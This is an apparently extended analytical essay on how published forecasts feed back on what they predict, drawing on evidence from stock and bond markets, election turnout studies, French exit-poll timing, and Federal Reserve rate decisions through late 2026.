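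Markets have also reacted to a published scenario about AI that readers treated as a forecast. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the small firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, AI has by then displaced masses of white-collar workers, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen by 38%. Share prices dropped the next day. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the main reason, even though its authors had said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

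It is hard to say how large that part was. According to TheStreet Pro's *More than Citrini, beyond cybersecurity and what to do now*, the financial media spent most of Monday blaming news about President Trump's tariffs, although its own commentator thought fears about AI did more damage. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined a group of shares exposed to AI over the three trading days centred on February 24, which include that Monday. Only some of the companies that attracted attention fell sharply, so investors were apparently distinguishing between businesses instead of selling everything connected with AI. But a three-day window can't separate the memo's effect from that of other news in the same period. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the same difficulty with market reactions to new Chinese models. It also describes the difficulty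 of choosing a window, which takes some judgement because DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27.

### The faulty forecast of election night 2018

A forecast that is wrong for a known technical reason avoids some of these problems. On November 6, 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight was running an automated forecast of the US House elections that updated as votes came in. At around 8:15 p.m., the published probability that Republicans would keep the House jumped to 60% because the program's estimates from partial vote counts were biased. FiveThirtyEight soon changed the program to wait for projected winners, and the Democrats won the House.

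While the error was live, traders on the betting market PredictIt pushed the odds of a Republican victory above 50%. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that US government bond yields also rose briefly, by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Yields probably rose because investors expected a Republican House to spend more and tax less, which would raise inflation, and lenders want higher yields when they expect inflation. A rise of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 0.2% to 0.3%.

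The error is useful because it moved the forecast away from what the facts supported. If the forecast had been correct, good early results for Republicans would have raised both FiveThirtyEight's number and bond yields, even if no bond trader had ever looked at FiveThirtyEight, and the data couldn't have separated the effect of the forecast from the effect of the results. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this problem arises whenever a forecaster always turns the same facts into the same forecast, because there are then no cases with the same facts and different forecasts to compare. Adding randomness to the forecasts solves the problem, and an error does something similar by accident.

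The accident was not truly random, though, because FiveThirtyEight's program misread partial vote counts that traders could also see, and some traders may have made the same mistake on their own. Bond traders do respond to early results without a faulty forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *U.S. Treasury Market Action on Election Night 2016* (2018) describes how yields plunged that night when the early results were closer than expected, then rebounded once Donald Trump's victory was clear.

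Financial experts cited by Westwood and colleagues thought the 2018 movement was unlikely to be noise, because little else was happening in the United States and it was 1 a.m. in Britain, where they said the only open market was. The claim about the market is doubtful, since US government bonds trade around the clock. Still, the forecast more likely than not contributed, because yields rose suddenly and briefly at the time of the error, in the direction a Republican victory would imply. The evidence comes from a single evening, but it concerns one of the largest markets in the world and a forecast that a program published automatically.

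The episode also shows that a forecast can affect outcomes other than the one it predicts. The error probably affected bond yields that evening more than it affected which party won control of the House.

### From a price to a probability

Many forecasting questions ask whether a price will close above some threshold X. How much a push to the price matters then depends on how much the price would move anyway. Let σ be the daily volatility, meaning the typical size of a day's random movement, and T the number of trading days left. Random movements partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of time, to σ√T. If price changes roughly follow a normal distribution, then for a small push

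change in probability ≈ n(d) × push / (σ√T)

Here d is the distance from the current price to the threshold, in units of σ√T, and n(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at that distance. The curve is highest at d = 0, where it is about 0.4.

If an index with daily volatility of 1% is exactly at the threshold, a lasting push of 0.2% adds 0.4 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the chance that it closes above the threshold tomorrow. With 25 days left, volatility over the remaining period (σ√T) is 5%, and the same push adds only 1.6 points. If the threshold is 2% above the current price, the push adds about 1 point with one day left, because the index is unlikely to get there either way.

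The table applies the same reasoning to the *Mad Money* results, using exact normal probabilities because the approximation fails for large pushes. The volatilities are assumptions, all prices start at the threshold, and the last column assumes that the push lasts.

| Asset | Push | Daily volatility | Added after 1 day | Added after 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large index | 0.2% | 1% | 8 points | 1.6 points |
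| Largest companies on *Mad Money* | 0.67% | 1.5% | 17 points | 4 points |
| Smallest companies on *Mad Money* | 6.69% | 4% | 45 points | 13 points |

Cramer's effect on prices partly faded, so the figures in the last column for his picks are too high. Even so, a recommendation seen by a few hundred thousand people could nearly determine whether a small company's shares closed higher the next day.

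The index row probably overstates what a forecaster could do. If the companies in an index are worth $50 trillion, a 0.2% push adds $100 billion to their value, while the average *Mad Money* recommendation added $56 million. A 0.01% push, still worth $5 billion, changes the one-day probability by 0.4 percentage points. Any one forecaster is therefore likely to have almost no effect on a large index, unless very many investors follow the same model or the forecaster has unusual authority, as a central bank does.

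The size of the push, which these figures take as given, depends on what the forecast claims. A published 70% chance that the index will close above today's price implies an expected gain of about 0.5% if the question resolves tomorrow, and 2.6% if it resolves in 25 days. If all traders believed the forecast and cared only about expected gains, they would immediately bid the price up by that amount, and the chance of closing above the old price would become 70%. In that extreme case, exposure is 1 at either horizon. If the price moves only a tenth as far, exposure is about 0.1. The longer question is harder to influence because the same exposure requires a push five times as large, and other traders have 25 days to undo it.

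A tiny price change can noticeably shift the odds on a very short question, even for a heavily traded asset. If Bitcoin's daily volatility is 2.5%, its typical movement over five minutes is about 0.15%, and pushing the price up by 0.02% adds about five percentage points to the chance that it ends above its starting price. A forecast would have to reach traders almost instantly to do this. Someone could also move the settlement price deliberately by trading, without anyone reading a forecast.

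## Do election forecasts change who votes and who wins?

The faulty forecast of November 2018 appeared after most Americans had voted, so it could hardly affect who won the House. A forecast published weeks earlier reaches people who haven't decided whether to vote or for whom. Because each of them has only one vote, a forecast can change the winner only if it influences many voters in the same direction, or influences one of the few people whose decisions count for more, such as a large donor or a senior official.

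### Bandwagon, underdog and turnout effects

Some voters switch to a candidate because they expect her to win, which is the bandwagon effect. They may take her lead as a sign that other people know something good about her, or they may enjoy backing a winner. In the underdog effect, voters switch to the candidate they expect to lose. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* describes these as sympathy votes that offset a losing party's decline. A forecast can also affect whether people vote at all. The leader's supporters may stay at home because they think she is safe (complacency), and her opponent's supporters because they think he is beaten (discouragement).

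| Effect | What voters do | Exposure of "Will the leader win?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Switch to the leader | Positive |
| Underdog | Switch to the trailing candidate | Negative |
| Complacency | Leader's supporters stay at home | Negative |
| Discouragement | Trailing candidate's supporters stay at home | Positive |

Because these effects push in opposite directions, a forecast could change what many people do and still barely change the result.

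The usual explanation of the turnout effects comes from a rule that the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out in 1968. A person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, and C is the cost of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P.

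A forecast that lowers P, the chance that one vote decides the election, may not affect turnout, since P is already tiny in a national election. Suppose P is one in ten million, and the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. For a voter who counts only her own $100, the expected benefit of voting is a thousandth of a cent, so no forecast could make a difference. For a voter who counts everyone's benefit equally, it is $3,000, and a forecast that cuts P to a hundredth of its former value reduces it to $30. Many people probably don't calculate this and have only a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. However they judge P, people with a strong sense of duty vote anyway, so forecasts should mainly affect those who were already close to staying at home.

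### Simon's election curve

In his 1954 argument about election polls, Herbert Simon uses the square from the pencil puzzle in the first section. The candidate's predicted share of the vote runs along the bottom, and the share she gets after the forecast is published runs up the side. Bandwagon voters raise the curve where the prediction is above 50% and lower it where the prediction is below 50%, and underdog voters do the opposite. As before, a forecast is accurate where the curve meets the diagonal.

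If a bandwagon effect draws voters to the predicted winner, an accurate forecast can change who wins. Suppose a candidate would get 49% of the vote without a forecast. She gains two points for each point the published forecast puts her above 50%, and loses two for each point below, up to a maximum change of three points. If the forecast is 49%, she gets 47%, so the forecast is wrong. Forecasts of 46% and 52% would both be correct, but she would lose with the first and win with the second.

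Underdog effects alone can't make a forecast of defeat come true for a candidate who would otherwise have won, provided that a forecast of an exact tie has no effect on voters. A candidate who would have won 51% without a forecast still gets 51% after a forecast of 50%, and she gets more if the forecast puts her behind.

In a close enough race, a forecast can change the winner by influencing only a few voters. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines a presidential election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and the last ten voters will each decide by flipping a coin. Jones wins only if all ten flips go his way, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and in response 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine, and his chance of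 winning is above 99.9%. The analyst looks like an excellent forecaster, but her prediction would almost certainly have been wrong if she had kept it to herself.

This only works if voters believe the analyst. Palacio-Vera concludes that when nearly everyone wants to do what others do, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. We would need data on real voters to know how many behave like those 18 people.

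### How people react to win probabilities

Election forecasters used to report mainly vote shares, such as 52% to 48%. Many now publish the chance of winning, which is usually much further from 50%. Westwood and colleagues tested whether this change affects voters.

In their survey experiment, 4,151 Americans read about a hypothetical Senate race between a well-qualified candidate who shared the respondent's views and a less qualified one who did not. Some respondents saw the preferred candidate's projected vote share, which varied from 45% to 55%. Others saw the equivalent chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both. On average, seeing the chance of winning made people 0.07 more certain who would win, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect was larger when their candidate was ahead.

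Stating the forecast as a chance of winning also made the race look much less close. When the forecast gave the candidate 55% of the vote, respondents expected her to get 56.5%. When it gave her the equivalent 87% chance of winning, they expected her to get 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Part of the reason is that some respondents confused the chance of winning with vote share. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave practically the same number as their estimate of her vote share.

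About 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Saying so is easy, so Westwood and colleagues also built a game in which voting cost money. The 1,171 players started with $15 and played five rounds, each time on one of two teams. A player could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Everyone on the winning team gained $2, and everyone on the losing team lost $2. Before deciding, players saw a vote share and a chance of winning, supposedly calculated from a poll of the players. The researchers had actually drawn both numbers at random, so any reaction must have come from the forecast itself and not from facts behind it.

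Players voted less often as their forecast chance of winning moved away from 50%. A forecast 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a forecast 40 points from 50% lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The drop was similar whether a player's team was ahead or behind, so players showed both complacency and discouragement.

Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of vote share, but their estimates for the two kinds of forecast were similar. Voting fell by about 0.17 percentage points for each point of win probability and 0.13 for each point of vote share. The second estimate is very imprecise because vote shares stayed within ten points of even, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore them. In practice, though, win probabilities give readers far more extreme numbers to react to than vote shares do.

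Players did not follow Riker and Ordeshook's rule exactly. Winning paid $4 more than losing and voting cost $1, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if their vote had at least a 25% chance of deciding the round. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the group size they told players, from about 32 to 512 members. A vote is much less likely to decide the result in a larger group, yet group size made no detectable difference to the forecast's effect. Players seem to have used the forecast as a rough sign of whether voting was worthwhile.

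The paper's evidence from real elections is correlational. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one presidential candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. The comparison adjusts for past voting, party and the actual margin, but people who follow politics less may be both more likely to expect a clear win and less likely to vote. The surveys also don't show where people's expectations came from.

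### The dispute over turnout

Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, argued that the survey experiment contradicted its authors' hypothesis because people who saw win probabilities were underconfident. He was right on one measure, since respondents who read that their candidate had an 87% chance of winning put her chance at only 69.9%. But respondents who saw the equivalent vote share put it even lower, at 59.6%. Those who saw the 87% figure also expected her to get nearly two thirds of the vote, and the experiment can't show which of their two beliefs would keep someone at home. The game avoids this problem because it measures voting directly.

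Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who were running similar experiments at the time, made a more damaging objection. They found that win probabilities had no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even when they combined four studies with 854 participants (p = 0.13). They agreed that win probabilities make races look too lopsided. In one of their studies during the 2016 campaign, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning guessed that the forecast gave her 60.5% of the vote, when it gave her 52.6%. But Urminsky pointed out that this misperception is small when a race is close, and that when it is large, a huge number of people would have to stay home to change the winner. He added that vote shares also mislead people, by making clear favourites look like toss-ups.

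The authors replied that an effect on intentions is nearly impossible to detect when 93% of people say they will vote, so they made voting costly in the game. The statistician Andrew Gelman compared the two papers and thought that they agreed about perceptions and that Urminsky and Shen's null result was too noisy to settle whether forecasts affect turnout. He doubted that such a small influence could have a large effect on behaviour, but noted that a small effect could change the result of a close election.

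Gelman's position seems about right. The game is good evidence that a lopsided forecast can discourage people from paying a small amount to vote, but it leaves out the habit and sense of duty that can lead people to vote in real elections. Measuring the size of the effect outside the laboratory requires data from those elections.

### Voters who already knew the result

The largest effect comes from France. Before 2005, the whole country voted on the same Sunday, and people in its territories in the Americas and French Polynesia could still vote after the mainland's polls had closed. At 8 p.m. in Paris, when it was early afternoon in the American territories and morning in French Polynesia, television channels announced estimates that were typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. A reform moved voting in these western territories to Saturday, so that their residents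 voted without knowing the result.

*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares turnout in the presidential elections before and after the reform. Average turnout in the western territories rose from 46% in 2002 to 65% in 2007. In France's eastern territories, which had always voted before the mainland result, it rose from 55% to 64%. The western increase was about 10 percentage points larger, or 11 in the full calculation. A working paper by Morton, Müller and colleagues (2013) had put the effect at about 12 points, the number that Westwood and colleagues cite. Comparisons that include the mainland and all six elections from 1981 to 2012 give roughly 6 to 14 points, depending on how they treat long-term trends.

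The reform had no significant effect on turnout in parliamentary elections, where western voters had known which party had won nationally but not who would represent their own constituency. This suggests that people had been staying at home because the presidential race was over, and not because of something else about those territories.

However, these voters had seen much more conclusive information than a forecast. The western territories had only about 1.5% of the electorate, and in most of the elections they could not have changed the result even if everyone there had voted the same way. The 11-point effect is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect a forecast could have by making a race look decided. Because the territories had so few voters, the effect could hardly have changed who became president.

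Less conclusive information has had smaller effects. During the second round of France's 2017 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before polling stations closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found that turnout fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points afterwards. A later comparison that also used the 2022 election lowered the estimate to 1.1 points. The effect was stronger near the Belgian border, where people were presumably more likely to have seen the polls.

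Evidence from the United States is harder to interpret. Television networks have often named a winner while people on the West Coast were still voting, most notoriously in 1980. Westwood and colleagues describe the effects of these early calls on western turnout as small but meaningful. Morton and colleagues call the same literature limited and inconclusive, partly because some of the survey data were unreliable, and their reading seems safer.

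Other researchers have told randomly chosen voters that a race was close. According to Westwood and colleagues' summary of these experiments, Daniel Biggers and colleagues raised turnout among the people they reached by telephone and told about polls showing a closer race. Postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect in that study or in one by Alan Gerber and colleagues. This may be because too few recipients read the postcards, but nobody knows how many did.

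### Do voters join the winning side?

The evidence that forecasts change people's choice of candidate is weaker. Morton and colleagues found that western voters who still turned out after the exit polls were more likely to choose the expected winner. Some voters may have switched to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect), or the loser's supporters may have been more likely to stay at home. In 2017, the early exit polls may instead have had a small underdog effect, reducing the winner's margin by at most one point.

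Laboratory results depend on the setting. Morton and colleagues note in their review that people vote with the majority when the experimenter pays them to. But in an American experiment published in 1971, people switched to the leader or the underdog only when they received both poll results and material designed to stir their emotions. News coverage of forecasts often includes such material, so an experiment that shows people only numbers may understate a forecast's effect on votes.

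Bandwagons seem most plausible in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party and voters may know little about them. In *Expectations and Preferences*, Larry Bartels proposed that voters' preferences depend partly on whom they expect to win the nomination, which would explain Gary Hart's sudden rise in the 1984 Democratic race. Morton and colleagues also describe some evidence from California's 2008 presidential primary. The state required some small precincts to vote entirely by mail, so many of their residents voted before the final days of the campaign. Barack Obama, the front-runner by then, did worse in those precincts than in others. But candidates who had dropped out did better there, so late voters had learned more than who was ahead.

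### Donors, candidates and officials

A forecast can also affect an election by changing what donors, campaigns and potential candidates do. Donors may stop giving to a candidate who looks beaten, and campaigns may send staff and advertising to the races that look closest. Research cited by Westwood and colleagues links coverage of who is ahead to donations and mobilisation, and finds that how close candidates think a race is affects how they campaign. One person entered a race because of a fake poll.

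Election forecasts may also affect what officials do. In October 2016, FBI director James Comey told Congress he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said he had felt a duty to do so because he was certain she would win. The Obama administration's response to Russian interference in the election was also muted, reportedly in part because it was confident Clinton would win. If either decision cost her votes, the widespread expectation that she would win reduced her chances.

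Neither case isolates the effect of a published probability, because polls, commentators and colleagues all gave officials the same impression. But the number of readers matters much less for officials than for ordinary voters. A forecast that persuaded one FBI director might have had more influence on the election than one that persuaded ten thousand people in a safe state.

### How large an effect would flip a race?

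Suppose a forecast makes some of a candidate's supporters complacent and they stay at home, but it doesn't affect whether her opponent's supporters vote. If she would otherwise have won by one point, 50.5% to 49.5%, she loses once about 2% of her voters stay at home (1 / 50.5). If she would have won by six points, 53% to 47%, she loses only if more than 11% do (6 / 53).

If only 30% of the leading candidate's supporters see and believe the forecast, turnout among them has to fall by 6.6% to flip the one-point race and by 38% to flip the six-point race. In the voting game, a forecast of 90% lowered voting by 6.9 percentage points. The same drop among these supporters would be just enough to flip the one-point race but far too small to flip the six-point race.

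Assuming that only the leading candidate's supporters react may overstate the forecast's effect, since players on trailing teams also voted less. If 15% of the opponent's supporters also see the forecast and react in the same way, the leading candidate still wins the one-point race, by about half a point. Westwood and colleagues argue that the audience was lopsided in 2016, because the websites and television channels that featured win probabilities leaned left.

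When forecasters expect a race to be decided by one point, they normally give each candidate a chance near 50%, which discourages hardly anyone from voting. The risk is a confident forecast of a race that turns out to be close. That happened in 2016, when forecasts gave Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning the presidency, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Forecasts may have caused her loss, but nobody has shown that they did.

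The same numbers give a rough upper limit for exposure. In an evenly matched race whose final margin typically differs from expectations by five points, a forecast that is 20 points too high for one candidate keeps about 1% of her supporters at home (30% of 3.4%). This reduces her margin by half a point. By the normal-curve formula from the previous section, her chance of winning then falls by about four points (0.4 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.04). Exposure is therefore about −0.2, and it moves closer to zero if the other side's supporters react as well.

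This is much larger than the 0.0135 assumed earlier for a Senate race and has the opposite sign. But it assumes the full effect from the game and an entirely one-sided reaction. With a more realistic turnout effect and some bandwagon voters offsetting it, exposure in a general election is probably close to zero and could be positive or negative.

### Market odds in the 2026 midterms

More American voters were shown win probabilities during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier midterm campaign, mainly because of the television deals described in the second section. Viewers could misread market odds in the same ways that participants in the experiments misread forecasts. Some may have thought a candidate priced at 90 cents was expected to get 90% of the vote.

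Relatively few traders set many of these prices, and a few thousand dollars could move nearly all midterm markets by at least five cents. A change of that size would have little effect on turnout, though. In the voting game, moving the forecast five points further from 50% lowered voting by less than one percentage point, and most voters never see the odds for their local race. Television probably also shows the cheapest-to-move prices least often.

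No study published since the election seems to have measured whether the odds changed turnout or votes. A good study would be hard to design because market odds follow the polls, and national television shows everyone the same price, leaving no obvious group of similar voters who didn't see it. Researchers would need something like the French time zones, or an error that pushed a widely shown price away from the polls for several days.

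AI election forecasts would reach voters in the same format as market odds, but for now far fewer people read them directly. An AI forecast is therefore more likely to matter if a campaign, donor or official relies on it than if voters read it.

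## Do central banks and governments act on what markets expect?

Some officials can read published odds on their own decisions. The clearest case is the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Eight times a year, the 12 voting members of its Federal Open Market Committee decide whether to change a benchmark interest rate. They can all see what traders expect, and they alone set the rate, so reach and elasticity could both be high. How much the odds influence the decision depends largely on how much the members mind surprising people.

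Traders' expectations are visible mainly in the prices of futures, contracts whose value depends on the benchmark rate's average level in a given month. If futures prices imply an expected rise of 8.5 basis points at the next meeting, and the only realistic choices are no change and a rise of 25 basis points, the implied chance of a rise is 8.5 / 25, or 34%.

### Why a central bank might deliver what traders expect

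An unexpected decision can set off heavy selling. Axios' *The "no surprises" Fed is in doubt* describes what happened in May 2013, when the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said it could soon start to slow its stimulus. Bond investors had not expected this, and their selling drove up long-term interest rates while the economy was still weak. Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor and later its chairman, remembered the episode. At a committee meeting in September 2015, he said he didn't want to raise rates until the market odds were far above 50%, and added, "In my perfect world it would be 100 percent."

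A simple model shows how this preference could make a forecast self-fulfilling. Let b be how strongly the committee prefers raising rates to leaving them alone on economic grounds, and let c be the cost of a complete surprise. If traders put the probability of a rise at p, a rise costs c(1 − p) in surprise and no change costs cp. The committee therefore raises rates if

b > c(1 − 2p)

At p = 0.5, a surprise would do equal harm either way, so the committee does what it prefers. At p = 0.9, it raises rates even if it would mildly prefer not to. If outsiders think b is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the true chance of a rise is (1 − c)/2 + cp, which is Chan's straight line from the first section with an exposure of c. If c = 0.25, moving the published odds from 30% to 70% raises the true chance from 45% to 55%. If c = 1, the true chance equals whatever odds are published.

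Exposure also depends on how close the decision is. If outsiders can narrow b to between −0.5 and 0.5, exposure doubles to 0.5. If the economic data show that b must be above 0.25, exposure is zero, because the committee raises rates whatever the odds.

The model leaves out that central banks often change what traders expect instead of changing the decision. In June 2022, the Fed switched at the last minute to an unusually large rate rise of 0.75 percentage points, and press reports led traders to expect it before the announcement. Changing expectations is easiest when there are weeks left for speeches and harder in the days before a meeting, when Fed officials stop speaking publicly about policy. A late change in the odds should therefore have the most influence.

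### What happens to a forecast that the bank steers by

A central bank could also use private forecasts because it thinks they contain information. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, examined a bank that sets rates to keep private inflation forecasts on target. They showed that if the bank does this strictly, there is typically no consistent outcome in which forecasters understand the bank's behaviour and forecast correctly.

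Suppose a central bank's inflation target is 2%, and raising the interest rate by one point lowers next year's inflation by half a point. Forecasters know whether inflation would be 2% or 3% without a change in rates, but the bank does not. If it would be 3%, and forecasters trust the bank to raise rates by the necessary two points, they will forecast 2%. If it would be 2%, they will also forecast 2%. The bank sees the same forecast in both cases, so it can't tell whether to raise rates. The forecast will be wrong if the bank does nothing in the first case or raises rates in the second.

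The bank can avoid this by responding less than fully. Suppose it raises rates by two points for every point by which the forecast exceeds the target. Forecasters who know that inflation would be 3% without a rate rise will then predict 2.5%. The bank raises rates by one point and the forecast comes true, but inflation is still half a point above target. A stronger response brings inflation closer to the target but makes policy more sensitive to errors in measuring the forecast. If the bank raises rates by 18 points per point of excess, the forecast is 2.1% and rates rise by 1.8 points in response to a gap of 0.1. A measurement error of 0.1 points would then change interest rates by 1.8 points and inflation by 0.9.

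Bernanke and Woodford also found that broader rules based on forecasts are prone to indeterminacy, where several sets of expectations could each come true. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that it ultimately needs its own model of the economy. In the example, a bank with such a model could work backwards from a forecast of 2.5% to the underlying 3%.

Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein studied a similar problem in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015), in which a government uses market prices to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a troubled bank's shares are worth $40 without a rescue and $70 with one, while a healthy bank's shares are worth $70. If investors are sure that the government will rescue a troubled bank, both banks trade at $70, and the government can no longer tell from the price which one needs help. Traders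 also have less reason to act on bad news, because they can't profit by shorting the troubled bank's shares if a rescue will restore their value. Bond and Goldstein show that prices can become less informative as a result.

The same applies to odds on the Fed's decisions. If the committee always did what traders expected, traders would gain nothing by studying the economy and would only have to predict each other's guesses. The odds would be very accurate, but they would no longer help the committee decide what to do.

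### Do traders follow the Fed, or does the Fed follow traders?

Fed decisions have rarely surprised traders in recent years. *Policy, News and Noise* (Karagedikli and Kuttner, 2025) uses futures prices from June 1989 to May 2025 to divide each change in the Fed's rate into three parts: what traders expected just after the previous meeting, how that expectation changed before the next one, and the surprise on the day. The standard deviation of the surprises fell from 7.7 basis points in 1989–93 to 1.8 in 2015–19, and was 2.7 between December 2021 and May 2025. In that last period, surprises accounted for only 0.6% of the variance in rate changes.

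This is strong evidence that traders know what the Fed will do, but not that their expectations influence its decisions. Karagedikli and Kuttner think the Fed announces its intentions clearly enough for traders to follow. The timing of traders' expectations supports this explanation. Between 2021 and 2025, expectations straight after the previous meeting accounted for 87% of the variance in rate changes, and revisions between meetings accounted for only 13%. The share from revisions should be larger if the Fed had often given in to traders who changed their minds between meetings. Many of those revisions were also responses to economic data, which the committee could see for itself.

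Traders sometimes misread the Fed's speeches and minutes and came to expect something other than what the committee then did. The committee therefore didn't always avoid surprises by doing what traders expected. But the Fed may have considered market expectations earlier, when it chose what to signal, and futures prices can't rule this out.

The committee's own projections also help show whether markets move towards the Fed or the Fed moves towards markets. Every quarter, its members publish where they think the rate should be over the next few years, in a chart known as the dot plot. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026) finds that when the median projection is 25 basis points higher than expected, market pricing rises by only about 5 basis points at first. Over the next two quarters or so, it rises further, to about 18 basis points above where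 it started. The Fed's actual rate also tends to end up there, although the margin of error is wide.

When traders and the Fed differ in their forecasts of the interest rate a year ahead, traders close about 27% of the gap in the next quarter and the Fed closes about 10%. For the rate two years ahead, the figures are 13% and 9%. The Fed therefore seems to move somewhat towards traders, though traders move more, especially as the date approaches. The estimates of the Fed's movement are statistically weak, and could reflect either news that changed both forecasts or projections that started too high.

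Prices can also influence the Fed when they aren't forecasts of its decisions. In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that since the mid-1990s, falls in share prices have tended to come before interest rate cuts. The committee's records suggest that members mainly worried that people would spend less because the falls had reduced their wealth. The Fed did not seem to react more than the effect on growth would justify. This is good evidence that policymakers pay attention to markets, but a fall in share prices can itself weaken the economy, which gives them a reason to cut rates whatever markets expect.

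To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers would need errors in the odds of a rate rise, similar to the errors in FiveThirtyEight's 2018 election forecast. They would need many such errors to measure an effect on the Fed, because it makes only eight decisions a year and most are easy to predict.

### The Fed under Kevin Warsh

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, has told traders less about the Fed's plans. In July he repeated a promise to "steer clear" of forward guidance, meaning hints about future rate decisions (Rosenberg and Rainey, *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight*, 2026). In September he told reporters, "I'm not in the forward guidance business" (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years*, 2026). If traders had been accurate only because the Fed told them what it would do, its decisions should have begun to surprise them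 more often.

The committee left rates unchanged in June, at Warsh's first meeting. The table shows the three decisions since then. The July odds come from Axios, the September odds from Roytburg's *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (2026), and the October odds from EconoTimes' *Fed Holds Rates at 3.75% to 4.00% After Markets Favored October Pause* (2026).

| Decision | Market odds beforehand | Result | Vote |
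|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 | 34% for a rise | No change | 9–3 |
| September 16 | 93% for a rise | Rise of 25 basis points | 12–0 |
| October 28 | 90.6% for no change | No change | 10–2 |

The Fed chose the more likely option all three times, but this is weak evidence that it follows market odds. If the odds were accurate and the Fed ignored them, the probability of this happening would be 0.66 × 0.93 × 0.906, or about 56%. If the Fed always followed the odds, the probability would be 100%. The record therefore favours the Fed following the odds over ignoring them by less than two to one.

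The July decision came closest to a real surprise. The odds of a rise had gone from 16% to 34% in a week after renewed fighting in the Persian Gulf raised oil prices, and by then Fed officials had stopped speaking publicly. At 34%, traders expected an average rise of 8.5 basis points, so leaving rates alone was a surprise about three times the typical size for 2021–25, provided the odds hadn't fallen again by the day of the decision. KSL's *Warsh vows not to 'waver' on inflation as divided Fed* reports that two-year bond yields fell after the announcement, which fits the idea that some investors had bet on a rise. But no change was still less surprising than a rise would have been. A better test would be a meeting where the Fed has economic reasons to act and traders are confident that it won't.

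The September and October surprises were only about 2 basis points each, so traders anticipated the decisions well without much guidance. One reason is that they could see the same data as the committee. Consumer prices had risen by 0.4% in August, four times as much as in July, and inflation had been above target for five years. The Fed also gave some guidance. Roytburg notes that Warsh hinted at the September rise in an August speech, and the committee still publishes its projections.

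Traders found it harder to predict details that the data did not determine. Brooks (2026), in *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, expected the September rise, but with one or two votes against it, and there were none. Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, reports that when the Fed held rates in October, governor Lisa Cook voted for a rise, although previews had not named her as a likely dissenter.

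Warsh's comments in July suggest that expectations could also have the opposite effect. Investors had driven up bond yields because they expected rate rises, and Warsh welcomed this but said it did not oblige the Fed to act. Higher yields make borrowing more expensive and slow the economy, so they partly substitute for a rate rise. A forecast of higher rates could therefore make a rise slightly less necessary, which would be negative exposure. The effect can't last long, because investors will let yields fall again once they see that the rise isn't coming.

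The Fed's next rate decision is due on December 9. After a report that the US had lost 6,000 jobs in November, traders still expected a quarter-point rise but dropped almost all their bets on a half-point one (Saphir, 2026, *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week*). Fed officials had signalled in recent weeks that they would raise rates further if the job market remained stable. If they do, nobody will be able to tell whether officials acted on traders' expectations, traders responded to officials' signals, or both responded to inflation.

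### The tariff pause of April 2025

The tariff pause of April 2025 is one of the best-known cases of a government, rather than a central bank, reacting to markets. On April 2, President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries. Over the next four trading days, the S&P 500 index fell by about 12%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4% to about 4.5%, even though investors who sell shares often buy these bonds for safety, which lowers yields. On April 9, hours after the higher tariffs took effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people "were getting a little queasy."

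This is more direct evidence than anything from the Fed, because Trump made the decision himself and named the market as a reason. Members of his administration also presented the pause as part of a negotiating plan, so we can't be sure how much the market mattered. Two days earlier, share prices had jumped within minutes of a false report of a 90-day pause, then fallen back when the White House denied it. This let Trump and his advisers see in advance how investors would react to a real pause.

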